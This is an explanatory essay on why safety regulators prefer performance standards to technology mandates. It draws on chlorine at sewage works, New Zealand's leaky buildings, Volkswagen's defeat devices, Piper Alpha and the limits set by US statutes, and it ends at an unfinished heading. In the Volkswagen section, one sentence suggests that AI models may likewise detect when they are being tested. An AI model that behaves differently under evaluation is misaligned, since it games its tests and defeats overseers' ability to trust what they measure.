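# Why Safety Regulators Set Performance Standards Instead of Requiring a Safer Technology, and What Their Mandates Allow

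## Kinds of safety rule and where a regulator's power comes from

Safety regulation uses binding legal rules to prevent harm that firms would not do enough to prevent on their own. The regulator is usually a government agency whose powers come from a legislature. When the agency learns of a safer way to do a dangerous job, it can order firms to adopt that method, or it can set a result that firms must achieve and let them decide how. Agencies often set a result instead of requiring a method, for reasons that are as much legal as technical.

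Chlorine gas at sewage works is a useful example because the danger is easy to understand and a substitute exists. Treatment plants use chlorine to kill germs in wastewater before they discharge it. They store it as a liquid under pressure, and if a tank ruptures, the liquid quickly becomes a gas that can kill. *Securing Wastewater Facilities* (2007), a report by the US Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a White House estimate that an attack on an urban chemical site that ruptured one chlorine rail car could kill up to 17,500 people. The most common substitute is sodium hypochlorite, in effect strong household bleach, which stays liquid when it spills.

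A regulator who wanted to protect the people living beside such a plant could write any of four rules.

| Rule for the sewage works | Kind of rule | Means or end? | One cause or the whole problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfect with bleach and keep no chlorine gas on the site | Technology mandate | Means | One cause |
| Release no more than a stated amount of chlorine in any hour | Performance standard | End | One cause |
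| Work out what could go wrong at your plant, write a plan to prevent it, and follow the plan | Management-based rule | Means | Whole problem |
| Operate safely | General duty | End | Whole problem |

A technology mandate, or design standard, names the equipment, process or design that a firm must use. An inspector can check compliance by walking round the site, for example to see whether it has chlorine tanks.

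A performance standard states a result and leaves the method to the firm. The plant could switch to bleach, or it could keep the gas and put the tanks in a sealed building with a scrubber, a device that washes gas out of the air. The inspector then has to measure the result, but for rare disasters there may be nothing to measure. A plant can go thirty years without a serious leak and still be one corroded valve away from one. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a workshop with officials from a dozen US agencies, similarly notes that a continuous monitor can verify smokestack emissions, but a plant's performance in a catastrophe has to be predicted, usually with a model.

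A management-based rule obliges a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish types of rule by the stage at which the regulator intervenes. Technology mandates apply when the firm acts, performance standards apply to its outputs, and management-based rules apply earlier, when the firm plans. Sewage works are already subject to a rule of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires any facility that stores at least 2,500 pounds of chlorine gas to prepare a risk management plan, but does not require one for bleach. A works that stops using the gas no longer has to prepare a plan, so the rule creates an incentive to switch to the safer chemical without requiring it. The incentive is weak because, by GAO's figures, a plan cost large works from under $1,000 to a little over $31,000 to prepare,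 while conversion cost from about $650,000 to just over $13 million.

A general duty is a broad obligation to operate safely that specifies no method or numerical limit. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Such a duty can cover dangers that the regulator did not foresee, but it gives the manager of a sewage works very little guidance on what to do day to day, and the penalty may come only after an accident.

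The two right-hand columns of the table come from the work of Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study by a committee on which he sat, sets them out in full. A rule requires either a means (do this) or an end (achieve this). Separately, it can be "micro", dealing with one contributor to the harm, or "macro", directing the firm's attention to the harm as a whole. The Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, D.C., shows why the second distinction matters. George Hawkins, who ran the city's water utility, told a House subcommittee in his 2011 testimony, *Preventing Chemical Terrorism*, that six 90-ton rail cars stood there on September 11, 2001, some full of chlorine and others of sulphur dioxide, also a toxic gas. A ban on chlorine alone would have left the sulphur dioxide in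 place, whereas a duty to analyse every hazard on the site would have covered both gases, provided that the managers did the analysis honestly.

Everyday use of these labels is less consistent. Many officials call rules that require a management plan "performance-based", although such rules set no level of performance. They call technology mandates "prescriptive", often as a criticism, but a rule that requires managers to write a plan also prescribes something.

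Coglianese and colleagues describe performance and design standards as the two ends of a spectrum, and some rules fall between them. One example is a long-standing American rule on workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, sets numerical limits on workers' exposure to listed substances. For many substances, the limit applies to average exposure over an eight-hour shift. These limits are a performance standard, but the rule, which the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Subpart Z Toxic and Hazardous Substances* reproduces, also ranks the methods for meeting them. Employers must first use engineering controls, such as ventilation, or administrative ones, such as shorter shifts near the source, wherever these are feasible. They may use respirators and other protective equipment only for the excess exposure that remains.

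The ranking is enforceable. *Embracing Engineering*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists, describes a plant where respirators had brought exposure "behind the mask" below the legal limit, although the air in the room was still above it. The plant's managers thought this met the standard. The OSHA inspector disagreed and told them to adopt any engineering or administrative control that was technically and economically feasible. The plant could choose the specific control, but it had to try these kinds before relying on respirators.

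A performance standard can also turn into a technology mandate without a change in its form. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, told a US pipeline safety committee that if firms can reach the required end in only one way, the rule gives them no more freedom than an order to use that way. If the permitted chlorine release is zero, for example, only a plant with no chlorine can be sure of complying. At the opposite extreme, a very broad performance standard becomes a general duty. A Mercatus Center paper records a saying at the US Federal Aviation Administration that "Be safe" is the purest performance standard.

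### Inherently safer technology and the order of safeguards

OSHA's preference for ventilation over masks is one example of how safety engineers rank safeguards. EPA and OSHA's *Chemical Safety Alert* (2015) lists the four kinds of safeguard that chemical engineers use, from most to least desirable.

Inherent safeguards remove or reduce the hazard. One of the alert's examples is replacing chlorine gas with bleach. Passive safeguards are structures that work without power or human action, such as a dike around a storage tank that holds whatever leaks. Active safeguards have to operate at the right moment, such as a sensor that detects when a tank is nearly full and a valve that then shuts off the flow. Procedural safeguards depend on people, and include operating instructions, training and evacuation drills. The order runs from most to least reliable. Inherent safeguards come first because,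 as Trevor Kletz, the British engineer whose work the alert cites, put it, "What you don't have, can't leak." The other safeguards can fail, since a dike can crack, a sensor can break and a tired operator can skip a step.

Processes at the top of the list are called inherently safer technology. Substitution is the most thorough method, but the alert describes three others. A plant can hold less of the chemical, for instance in cylinders of 100 to 150 pounds instead of one-ton containers. It can keep the chemical in a milder state, for example by storing a gas as a refrigerated liquid at low pressure. Or it can simplify the equipment, with welded pipes in place of bolted joints that may leak. All four are easiest when engineers are still designing the plant.

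In practice, plants combine safeguards from all four levels. The alert's example is a storage tank that contains no more of a hazardous chemical than the process needs, stands inside a dike, has level alarms, and comes with written procedures for filling it. Any of these safeguards can fail, so plants use several in the hope that they will not all fail at once.

After putting inherent safety first, the alert repeats the two agencies' commitment from the year before that they "will not specify technology, design, or process selection" for chemical plants. The puzzle is why, in 2015, the regulators publicly said which kind of safeguard was best but declined to require it.

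### What "proven" can mean

People who want a regulator to mandate a safer process usually say that the process is proven. They may mean that firms already use it commercially, that it has been shown to cut accidents, or that it brings no new hazards. The claim of commercial use is well supported for bleach, but the claims about accidents and new hazards are less so.

Commercial use is easy to establish. Of the 206 large sewage works that answered a GAO survey for its 2006 report, only 85 still used chlorine gas, and 20 of those planned to stop. A regulator who required bleach would be asking for something that many works had already done. (A rule that demands a result existing commercial technology cannot yet deliver is a technology-forcing rule, and it raises different problems.)

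Evidence on accidents is much thinner. Hawkins testified that the change to bleach at Blue Plains had reduced accidents, but he gave no figures, and he was defending his own utility's decision. He also said that it had removed the threat of harmful exposure for 1.7 million people living nearby. No accident record could confirm that, because catastrophic leaks are so rare that one plant's record would probably look the same before and after the change. The case for bleach rests mainly on a prediction from chemistry rather than a count of accidents, though it is a strong argument that most engineers would accept. A dike can contain spilled bleach but not a cloud of chlorine. When a freight train carrying chlorine crashed at Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, nine people died and at least 529 were injured.

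Bleach brings several new hazards. It gives off chlorine gas if it mixes with acid, so Hawkins went too far when he said that the public no longer faced any risk. It is also about 14 percent chlorine, according to Scientific American's *Debate Rises on Whether to Ban Chlorine*, so replacing each pound of gas takes roughly seven pounds of bleach and means more deliveries through the surrounding streets. Managers of one Maryland plant told GAO that this was one reason they planned to spend about $4 million on ultraviolet lamps. A Virginia plant of similar size had converted to bleach for about $1.2 million. The lamps need no hazardous chemicals, but they may not work well in cloudy water.

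Sometimes the substitute moves the danger to other people. If the bleach manufacturer buys its chlorine by rail, the tank cars now go to a different town. Cutting the stock of a chemical can have a similar effect. EPA and OSHA warn that a plant that holds too little may need more frequent shipments, each of which could leak during unloading. Whether the total risk falls depends on how many people live near each site and along each route, which a regulator can't learn by looking only at the sewage works. The dispute over hydrofluoric acid in oil refineries involves the same difficulty, with higher stakes.

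### From statute to rule to court

An agency needs a mandate to require a technology, even one that is proven in every sense. A mandate is the set of powers and duties that a statute gives the agency. In the United States, Congress passes the statute, which typically names the agency, states a purpose, and sets out what the agency may or must require and from whom.

The limits can look arbitrary from outside. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required drinking-water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerability to attack. It also considered bills that would have encouraged or required sewage works to do the same, but none had become law when GAO reported in 2007. The two kinds of plant might store the same gas, and sometimes belonged to the same utility. About half the large sewage works in GAO's survey had completed or begun an assessment, most on their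 own initiative.

A statute can also settle what kind of rule the agency will write. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent such accidents. As Coglianese and Lazer recount, Congress in 1990 instructed the Department of Labor, acting through OSHA, to list dangerous chemicals and develop management practices for firms that used more than a specified amount of them. OSHA's rule, issued in 1992, required firms to analyse what could go wrong, develop procedures to reduce the risk and make sure staff followed them. A release limit alone would hardly have met the instruction, because Congress had asked for management practices.

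To turn a statute into a rule, an agency follows a procedure set out mostly in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It ordinarily publishes a proposal with its reasons and invites public comments, which come from firms, unions, residents and engineers. The agency must address the significant objections before it publishes the final rule, which may contain many commands of different kinds. The White House can influence which kinds it chooses. In a 1993 executive order, for example, President Clinton told agencies to specify performance objectives, where feasible, instead of the behaviour that firms must adopt.

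A firm or a citizens' group that the rule affects can then ask a federal court to review it. The judges ask whether the statute gave the agency the power to issue the rule, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether it gave a reasoned explanation that fits the evidence. They can uphold a rule that they would not have written themselves. The court can strike down a rule that fails on any of these grounds, and may send it back to the agency to try again. Firms can also accept a rule but dispute how an inspector has applied it. In workplace safety, these disputes go first to an independent tribunal, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, and can then go to the courts.

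Suppose a statute allows an agency to require plans for preventing chemical releases, and the agency orders every sewage plant to use bleach. A plant that prefers chlorine gas could argue that the power to require a plan doesn't let the agency choose the disinfectant. If the judges agree, they will strike down the order even if bleach is much safer, and the agency will be left with whatever rule it had before.

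## The argument for leaving the method to firms

A court could strike down an order to use bleach for exceeding the agency's powers without deciding whether the order was wise. Many regulators and economists think such orders are usually unwise even when the law allows them. Their argument has four premises. Firms know their plants better than regulators do. Plants differ, so a method required at all of them would cost too much at some. A rule that names a technology stops innovation. Regulators can measure the result, so they lose nothing by leaving the method open. If all this is true, an agency should set the required result and leave the engineering to the firm.

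Governments have adopted this conclusion as policy. In 1993, President Clinton instructed agencies to prefer performance objectives, but only as far as the law permits, in the White House's *Executive Order #12866*. The order also requires agencies to consider the costs of enforcement, including the government's own, so an agency that can't check a result has an official reason to choose another kind of rule. President Obama repeated the preference almost word for word in the White House's *Executive Order 13563* (2011). President Trump amended Clinton's order in 2025 but kept the preference for performance objectives, as Regulation Writers' *EO12866 amended by EO14215* shows. His amendment, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), also extended the order to independent agencies that the 1993 version had left out, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

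World Trade Organization members must also base their technical rules for products on performance rather than design "wherever appropriate", under Article 2.8 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. A government can shut out imports by writing a rule that describes what its own manufacturers already make. This is harder to do with a rule on how much weight a ladder must hold than with one that specifies the type of wood.

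There is little evidence behind the preference for performance standards. In 2003 Coglianese and colleagues looked for studies comparing them with design standards. They asked the officials and researchers at their workshop, searched the academic literature and appealed to an international mailing list, but found no systematic comparison. Several participants thought performance standards were probably better in the vast majority of situations, but acknowledged that they had little evidence. In *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review after Obama's order, the environmental economist Lori Bennear and Coglianese still knew of no such study. The case therefore depends heavily on the four premises, some of which are much stronger than others.

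### Firms know their plants better than regulators do

The people who run a plant know which valve sticks and which shift is short of staff. At a sewage works, they know how cloudy the water gets, and so whether ultraviolet lamps would disinfect it. An agency that oversees thousands of plants can't collect all of this, and some of it would be out of date before the agency finished writing a rule. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, a paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) use this as an economic argument for performance standards, saying that managers are better placed than officials to work out what their own business must do to reach a given goal.

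However, running a plant every day teaches managers little about disasters. Most have never seen one at their own site, while an agency that investigates accidents across an industry may have studied several. A small firm may not even have a safety engineer, and Coglianese and colleagues report that some firms would rather be told exactly what to do than pay to find out for themselves.

Even a well-informed firm has an interest in the result of its own safety analysis. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm, without anyone lying, chooses data and assumptions that make the option it already favoured look safe. A more disinterested engineer might see the problem in the same model immediately.

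Regulators can help small firms by publishing a code of practice, which describes one acceptable method without making it compulsory. A firm without engineers can copy the method, and a firm with a better idea can try to show that it works at least as well. But inspectors and firms often come to treat the code as the rule, so firms lose some of the promised freedom. Codes also do little about self-delusion, since the firms that depart from them are the ones relying on their own analysis. The premise is strong for the daily running of a large plant but much weaker for small firms and rare disasters.

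### Plants differ, so one method costs too much at some

Suppose a regulator wants two plants to cut the same risk by the same amount. One technology would do this at both, but it would cost $2 million at plant A and $10 million at plant B, perhaps because B is older and would have to rebuild half the site to fit it. This gap is realistic, since GAO found an even wider spread in the cost of converting large sewage works to bleach. If the regulator requires the technology, the two plants together spend $12 million.

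Under a performance standard, B can look for another method, and its engineers find one that gives the same reduction for $4 million. A still uses the original technology. The total cost falls to $6 million and nobody is less safe. This is the main economic argument for performance standards, and it is very strong with these numbers.

Now suppose that B's method delivers only 40 percent of the reduction, and that neither the regulator nor anyone else can observe this.

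| Rule | A spends | B spends | Total | Reduction at A | Reduction at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named technology | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million | Full | Full |
| Performance standard, B's method works | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | Full | Full |
| Performance standard, B's method falls short | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | Full | 40 percent |

On paper, B has complied in both of the lower rows and saved $6 million. To judge what that saving is worth, the regulator has to put a value on the protection. Making B spend $10 million would have been reasonable only if the full reduction there was worth at least that much. If it is worth exactly $10 million, the missing 60 percent is worth $6 million, which cancels the saving. If it is worth $20 million, the missing part is worth $12 million, and society has lost twice what B saved. At that value, B's method would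 have to deliver 70 percent of the reduction to break even.

Incentives make this worse over time. If nobody can see the difference, managers who pay for the full reduction get no credit for it, and competitors can undercut them with a cheaper method that looks just as good in the file. B's managers may believe their method works, because they can't observe the shortfall either.

A defender of performance standards can fairly answer that none of this counts against the cost argument itself. If the result can be measured, the regulator can detect B's shortfall and act on it. For some kinds of harm, regulators can give firms even more flexibility. Bennear and Coglianese point out in their Regulatory Review essay that an ordinary performance standard still makes every firm reach the same level, even if one can cut pollution much more cheaply than another. With tradable permits, the firm with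 lower costs can cut more and sell its spare permits to the other, which keeps total pollution the same at a lower cost. This works when it doesn't matter much where the reduction takes place. It would not work for a tank of chlorine gas, because extra safety at plant A does not protect the people who live beside plant B.

A regulator could also name the technology but let B use something else if B can show that it performs equally well, which lawyers call an equivalency clause. If the result can be measured, B can prove this and save the $6 million. If nobody can measure it, B has to spend the $10 million. Under a plain performance standard, the same uncertainty would favour B, because the regulator would have to show that B's method was inadequate. The choice between the two rules is therefore largely about whether the firm or its neighbours should bear the consequences of this uncertainty.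 Montgomery and colleagues object that equivalency clauses leave firms with extra search costs and uncertainty. They do, but that may be reasonable at a dangerous plant.

### A named technology freezes innovation

In a 1988 case about General Motors, a court remarked that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring the car to have lights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that this shows a lack of imagination, because an infrared system might one day be cheaper than headlights. Under a design standard requiring headlights, a carmaker that developed a good infrared system would still have to fit the lights, so it would have little reason to develop one. The company that sells the required equipment has a guaranteed market and a reason to lobby against any change.

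The example also shows how a performance standard can go wrong. Headlights let drivers see the road, but they also let pedestrians see the car. If the rule covers only the driver's view, a car with infrared and no lights complies, even though pedestrians can't see it. A rule that requires headlights protects pedestrians even if its drafters never thought about them.

Regulators have made this kind of mistake with real products. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review), Coglianese describes an early American standard that required medicine containers to be child-resistant. Manufacturers complied, but many adults could not open the containers either, and some left the caps off, which put children at more risk. Regulators took years to write a standard that covered both children and adults. The first American test for air bags used dummies the size of an average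 man, and bags that passed it put children and smaller adults in added danger.

Firms that are free to innovate will also not necessarily use that freedom to improve safety. Once a firm meets the limit, it gains little by doing better, so its engineers will mostly look for cheaper ways to meet it. The official test can also remove much of the freedom that a performance standard is meant to provide. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese's account of EPA's limits on engine emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. EPA had to specify the test in order to leave manufacturers free to choose their technology, and over several decades it added so many requirements that manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to understand them.

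The premise still has some force, because regulators are slow to revise rules and technologies do improve. Regulators can reduce the problem by combining the two approaches. The US Federal Railroad Administration, for example, has a design standard that requires passenger cars to have sections that absorb the force of a crash, and a performance standard for how much they must absorb in a test. In some cases, naming a technology may also do little harm. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe suggested that design standards might be better when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. Replacing chlorine gas with bleach comes close to meeting both conditions.

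### The result can be measured

The arguments about knowledge, cost and innovation explain why a firm left alone might find a better method, but they don't ensure that it will. The public's protection depends on the regulator's ability to check that the firm meets the standard, and the case for leaving the method to firms is weakest on this point.

Checking results works well for pollution that a monitor can record, but chemical explosions and reactor meltdowns are far too rare for a regulator to judge a plant's safety by counting them.

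Suppose that each plant of a certain type has the same constant chance, r, of a serious accident in any year, and that accidents at different plants are independent. The chance of seeing no accidents in n plant-years (a plant-year is one plant operating for one year) is then e^(−rn). A regulator who has seen no accidents can put an upper bound on r by finding the value at which the chance of such a record falls to a chosen threshold, which statisticians usually set at 5 percent. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 makes rn almost exactly 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n.

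Suppose the regulator wants to confirm that serious accidents happen no more than once in 10,000 plant-years. It needs 3/n to be no higher than 1/10,000, so n has to be 30,000 plant-years. Forty plants would need 750 years without an accident to reach that total. A single accident would raise the requirement to nearly 1,200 years. Engineers would have rebuilt every plant several times by then, so the record would describe plants that no longer existed.

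A regulator can learn much less from a shorter record than people tend to assume. After 30 years without an accident, the same 40 plants have run for 1,200 plant-years, and the upper bound on their accident rate is 1 in 400 a year, 25 times the target. If the plants meet the target, they have an 89 percent chance of getting through those 30 years without an accident, and if they are ten times more dangerous, they still have a 30 percent chance. The clean record is some evidence of safety, but it is only about three times as likely at the safe plants as at the dangerous ones.

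Regulators have two ways round this. One is to count smaller events that happen often enough to measure. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks unplanned reactor shutdowns and safety systems that are out of service. These figures are useful, but the regulator has to assume that they rise and fall with the risk of a meltdown. Of the commission's staff who answered GAO's questions, 60 percent thought that the wider reform, which put more weight on such indicators, would reduce margins of safety.

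Regulators can also ask for a prediction from a computer model. A model of a building fire has to include assumptions about how people react to an alarm and what the building contains. Ten years later, a new tenant may have filled the building with furniture that burns much faster. The firm usually knows the model better than the regulator does, which brings back the problem of self-delusion.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

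Measurement can fail even when the harm is common. New Zealand's performance-based building code allowed builders to put up tens of thousands of houses that later rotted, although rot is easy to see once the damage is bad enough.

A 1986 review found that New Zealand's building rules were disparate and inefficient and left little room for cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with broad objectives for health, safety and the protection of property, and created a Building Industry Authority to work out how builders could show that they had met those objectives. Local councils approved buildings, but an owner could use a private certifier instead, and the council had to accept the certifier's judgment. The Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction.

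Builders used their new freedom to put up homes with smooth outer walls made of large panels or synthetic stucco. Rain got in behind this cladding and could not easily get out, and the timber frames rotted. Signs of trouble appeared in the mid-1990s. By 2002 the government had an inquiry under way, led by a former senior civil servant, Don Hunn. As May recounts, Hunn's inquiry found that the code had no objective about providing shelter and gave too little detail about keeping moisture out. It also found no approved way of showing that a building was weathertight, and an inadequate system for certifying products such as cladding. (Bennear and Coglianese's essay goes slightly too far when it describes the standards as not covering weatherproofing at all.)

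Councils and certifiers therefore had to judge unfamiliar cladding with almost no guidance, and many certifiers had little training. May describes a race to the bottom in which strict certifiers risked losing business to lenient ones, because developers could choose which council area to build in and whether to use the council or a private certifier.

The damage was far larger than early reports suggested. In a 2009 study cited in Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had the problem, with a consensus figure of 42,000. It put the cost of dealing with those 42,000 homes at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

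The minister responsible defended the code in a statement published by Scoop, *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002). He said that the inquiry had not found a leak in any building that complied with the code, and that the difficulty was in determining when buildings complied. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because if a code requires buildings to keep out water, any building that leaks fails to comply, and the claim is true almost by definition. Buyers needed to know whether their house complied before they moved in, and the system gave them no reliable way to find out.

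It would be wrong to blame performance standards alone, however. Builders in Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive rules. May thinks that the old New Zealand system would probably also have let in the faulty materials, but that officials would have caught the problem before it became a crisis. In Vancouver, the authorities stopped the use of the cladding until they had updated the code. The New Zealand inquiries still supported performance-based rules, though they wanted much better checks. (Rules that set a general goal for outside walls came under scrutiny again after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London.)

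### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Unlike New Zealand's builders, who had a vague goal and no good test, Volkswagen faced an exact limit on nitrogen oxides and a detailed laboratory test, but it found a way to cheat.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, software that detected when a car was undergoing the official test. The software kept emissions within the limit during the test, but switched to a setting that gave better fuel economy and power on the road. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the cars polluted at more than 40 times the legal limit on the road and that the deception lasted nearly seven years. It led to a $14.7 billion settlement and the resignation of the chief executive.

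The firm's better knowledge of its own product, which is supposed to be an advantage of performance standards, made the fraud possible. The firm also had an obvious motive. AEI, an American think tank, explains that a nitrogen oxide trap, a common device for controlling these gases, needs extra diesel to burn off what it collects. Because that fuel doesn't help move the car, a trap that works properly increases fuel use and reduces performance.

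EPA should have been ready for this, because in 1998 it had sued the main makers of heavy truck engines over a very similar scheme. The official test for those engines averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). The engines passed, but after some time on the open road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mixture to improve responsiveness. Coglianese and Nash put the excess pollution at more than a million tons and write that it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then a record for EPA.

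A technology mandate would not necessarily have stopped Volkswagen from evading emissions limits. Its cars had pollution-control equipment, but their software turned it down outside the laboratory, so an inspector who checked only that the equipment was there would have passed every car. Volkswagen could evade the limits because the software could detect when a car was being tested, a problem that may also affect tests of AI models.

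Regulators can make up for a bad test if they can measure the harm directly. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. EPA could have done the same years earlier. Unannounced tests under real conditions make cheating much harder, and they let the regulator keep the performance standard. They don't help with an accident that might happen once in 10,000 years, because real conditions almost never produce the event the regulator wants to measure.

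### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Regulators mainly address the risk of such accidents through the safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The regulator examines the firm's reasons for believing that a disaster is unlikely, instead of waiting to see whether one happens. Britain used versions of this method for nuclear sites and onshore chemical plants before the best-known example, which came from an oil platform.

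On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the disaster had most probably begun when one pump failed and the night shift started another, unaware that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, escaped and exploded. The fire later burst the large gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms.

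Government inspectors had visited the platform shortly before the disaster. Cullen thought the inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety, and that the detailed regulations of the time encouraged firms to think about compliance instead of danger. His 1990 report recommended a new system, which Parliament and the government introduced through the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. Responsibility for regulating offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.

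Under the new regulations, an operator could not lawfully run a platform until HSE had accepted the operator's safety case for it. In the safety case, the operator had to identify everything that could cause a major accident, estimate how likely each accident was and how many people it might kill, and describe the equipment and management that would prevent or contain it. The operator also had to show that it had reduced the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law this means that a firm must adopt a further safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure removes.

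If HSE knows of a safer technology, this last test lets it ask why the operator hasn't installed it, without having to order the operator to do so. The operator has to give a good answer before it can operate. Plant B, from the cost example, would still choose its own method, but it would have to explain in advance why its $4 million method was good enough and could no longer rely on the regulator's ignorance.

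Accidents are too rare to test the calculations directly. In its guidance, for example, HSE asks operators to show that a major accident would make the platform's emergency refuge unusable no more than about once in 1,000 years. By the 3/n rule, an operator with one platform would need 3,000 years without such an accident to confirm that figure from experience. The operator has to calculate the figure from the failure rates of pipes, valves and walls instead, and HSE has to decide whether to believe the calculation.

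The British government also used a technology mandate alongside the safety case. In 1989, before Cullen's inquiry had finished, it required operators to fit emergency shut-off valves to the pipelines at their platforms. Burst pipelines had done much of the damage on Piper Alpha, and the government did not want to wait for each operator to decide that the valves were needed.

The record since then is encouraging. No fire or explosion on a British platform has killed nearly as many people. Assuming a round figure of 250 installations over 30 years, or 7,500 installation-years, the upper bound on the rate of such disasters is about 1 in 2,500 per installation per year. This is a much stronger record than one firm could produce, though it is an average and might hide a few dangerous platforms. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill also found that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore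 workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. American offshore rules relied more on detailed prescription at the time.

Neither fact isolates the effect of the safety case. Britain changed its regulator and fitted the new valves in the same few years, and oil companies everywhere had learned from Piper Alpha. Most of the accidents in the American comparison are ordinary ones, such as falls and crushed limbs, which are weak evidence of the chance of an explosion. Norway, which accounts for much of the European figure, has a somewhat different system from Britain's.

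There is also evidence that an installation can have an accepted safety case and still have poor safety. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found that many operators were not properly maintaining important safety equipment. All the installations were supposed to have an accepted case that relied on this equipment working.

The worst known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had finished the safety case the year before and had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated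 the safety case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format encourages this, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it could fail.

A regulator can correct for this bias only if its staff can find the flaws in a firm's argument, which requires knowing the technology almost as well as the firm's own engineers do. The agency must also be willing to reject a firm's case when doing so would stop production. The need for such expertise is hard to reconcile with the claim that firms know their plants better than regulators do. If the gap in knowledge is very large, the regulator has good reason to leave the choice of technology to the firm, but no reliable way to judge the firm's explanation of why its choice is safe.

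## What a statute lets a regulator require

Britain's offshore regulator can refuse a weak safety case because the law gives it that power. American regulators often know of a safer technology but have no clear power to require it. Some statutes fix the form a safety rule must take. One, for chemical plants, barred the regulator from requiring any particular measure. Many others leave unclear what the agency can require, and the courts then decide.

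### Statutes that fix the form of the rule

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency that regulates the safety of household goods. Under section 7 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, its safety standards can contain only "requirements expressed in terms of performance requirements" and requirements for warnings or instructions. The original act of 1972 also let CPSC regulate a product's design, construction and contents, and gave preference to performance requirements only where they were feasible. Congress removed the design powers in 1981, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. CPSC can still ban a product in some circumstances, but it can't order a manufacturer to fit a named device.

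Congress has asked for devices itself. In 1990 it made a private safety standard for automatic garage doors legally binding. It also told CPSC to require a further "feature or device" to keep the doors from trapping people if the private standards body had not added one by June 1992.

Section 111(b)(5) of the Clean Air Act bars EPA from requiring new factories and power plants to control air pollution by having them "install and operate any particular technological system of continuous emission reduction". The U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources* defines such a system to include any process that is "inherently low-polluting or nonpolluting", so the ban covers the pollution equivalent of inherently safer technology.

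EPA still has to choose a technology to write the rule. Its limit must reflect what a plant could achieve with the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. EPA works out what a plant using that system would emit and makes that figure binding, but the plant can meet it in some other way.

Section 111(h) makes an exception where a performance standard would not work, either because the pollutant can't be sent through a duct or chimney, or because measuring it is impracticable. EPA can then require a particular design, piece of equipment or way of working. The section includes an equivalency clause for firms that can prove another method cuts emissions at least as much, and EPA must return to a performance standard once one becomes feasible. (Section 111 deals with routine emissions. EPA's authority over refinery processes comes from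 elsewhere in the act and is a separate dispute.)

The Occupational Safety and Health Act is looser. Under section 6(b)(5), OSHA must, "whenever practicable", express its standards for toxic substances "in terms of objective criteria and of the performance desired". But section 6(b)(7), also reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, requires the agency to prescribe "control or technological procedures" where appropriate. This helps explain how OSHA can set a numerical limit for a chemical and still require employers to try ventilation before masks.

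| Statute | Usual form of the rule | When the agency may name a technology | How a firm can use something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 7 | Performance requirement or warning | Never, in a safety standard | Pass the test |
| Clean Air Act, section 111 | Emission limit | When emissions can't practicably be captured or measured | Meet the limit, or prove an equal reduction |
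| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 6(b) | Performance, "whenever practicable" | "Where appropriate" | Obtain a variance by proving equal safety |

### Table saws

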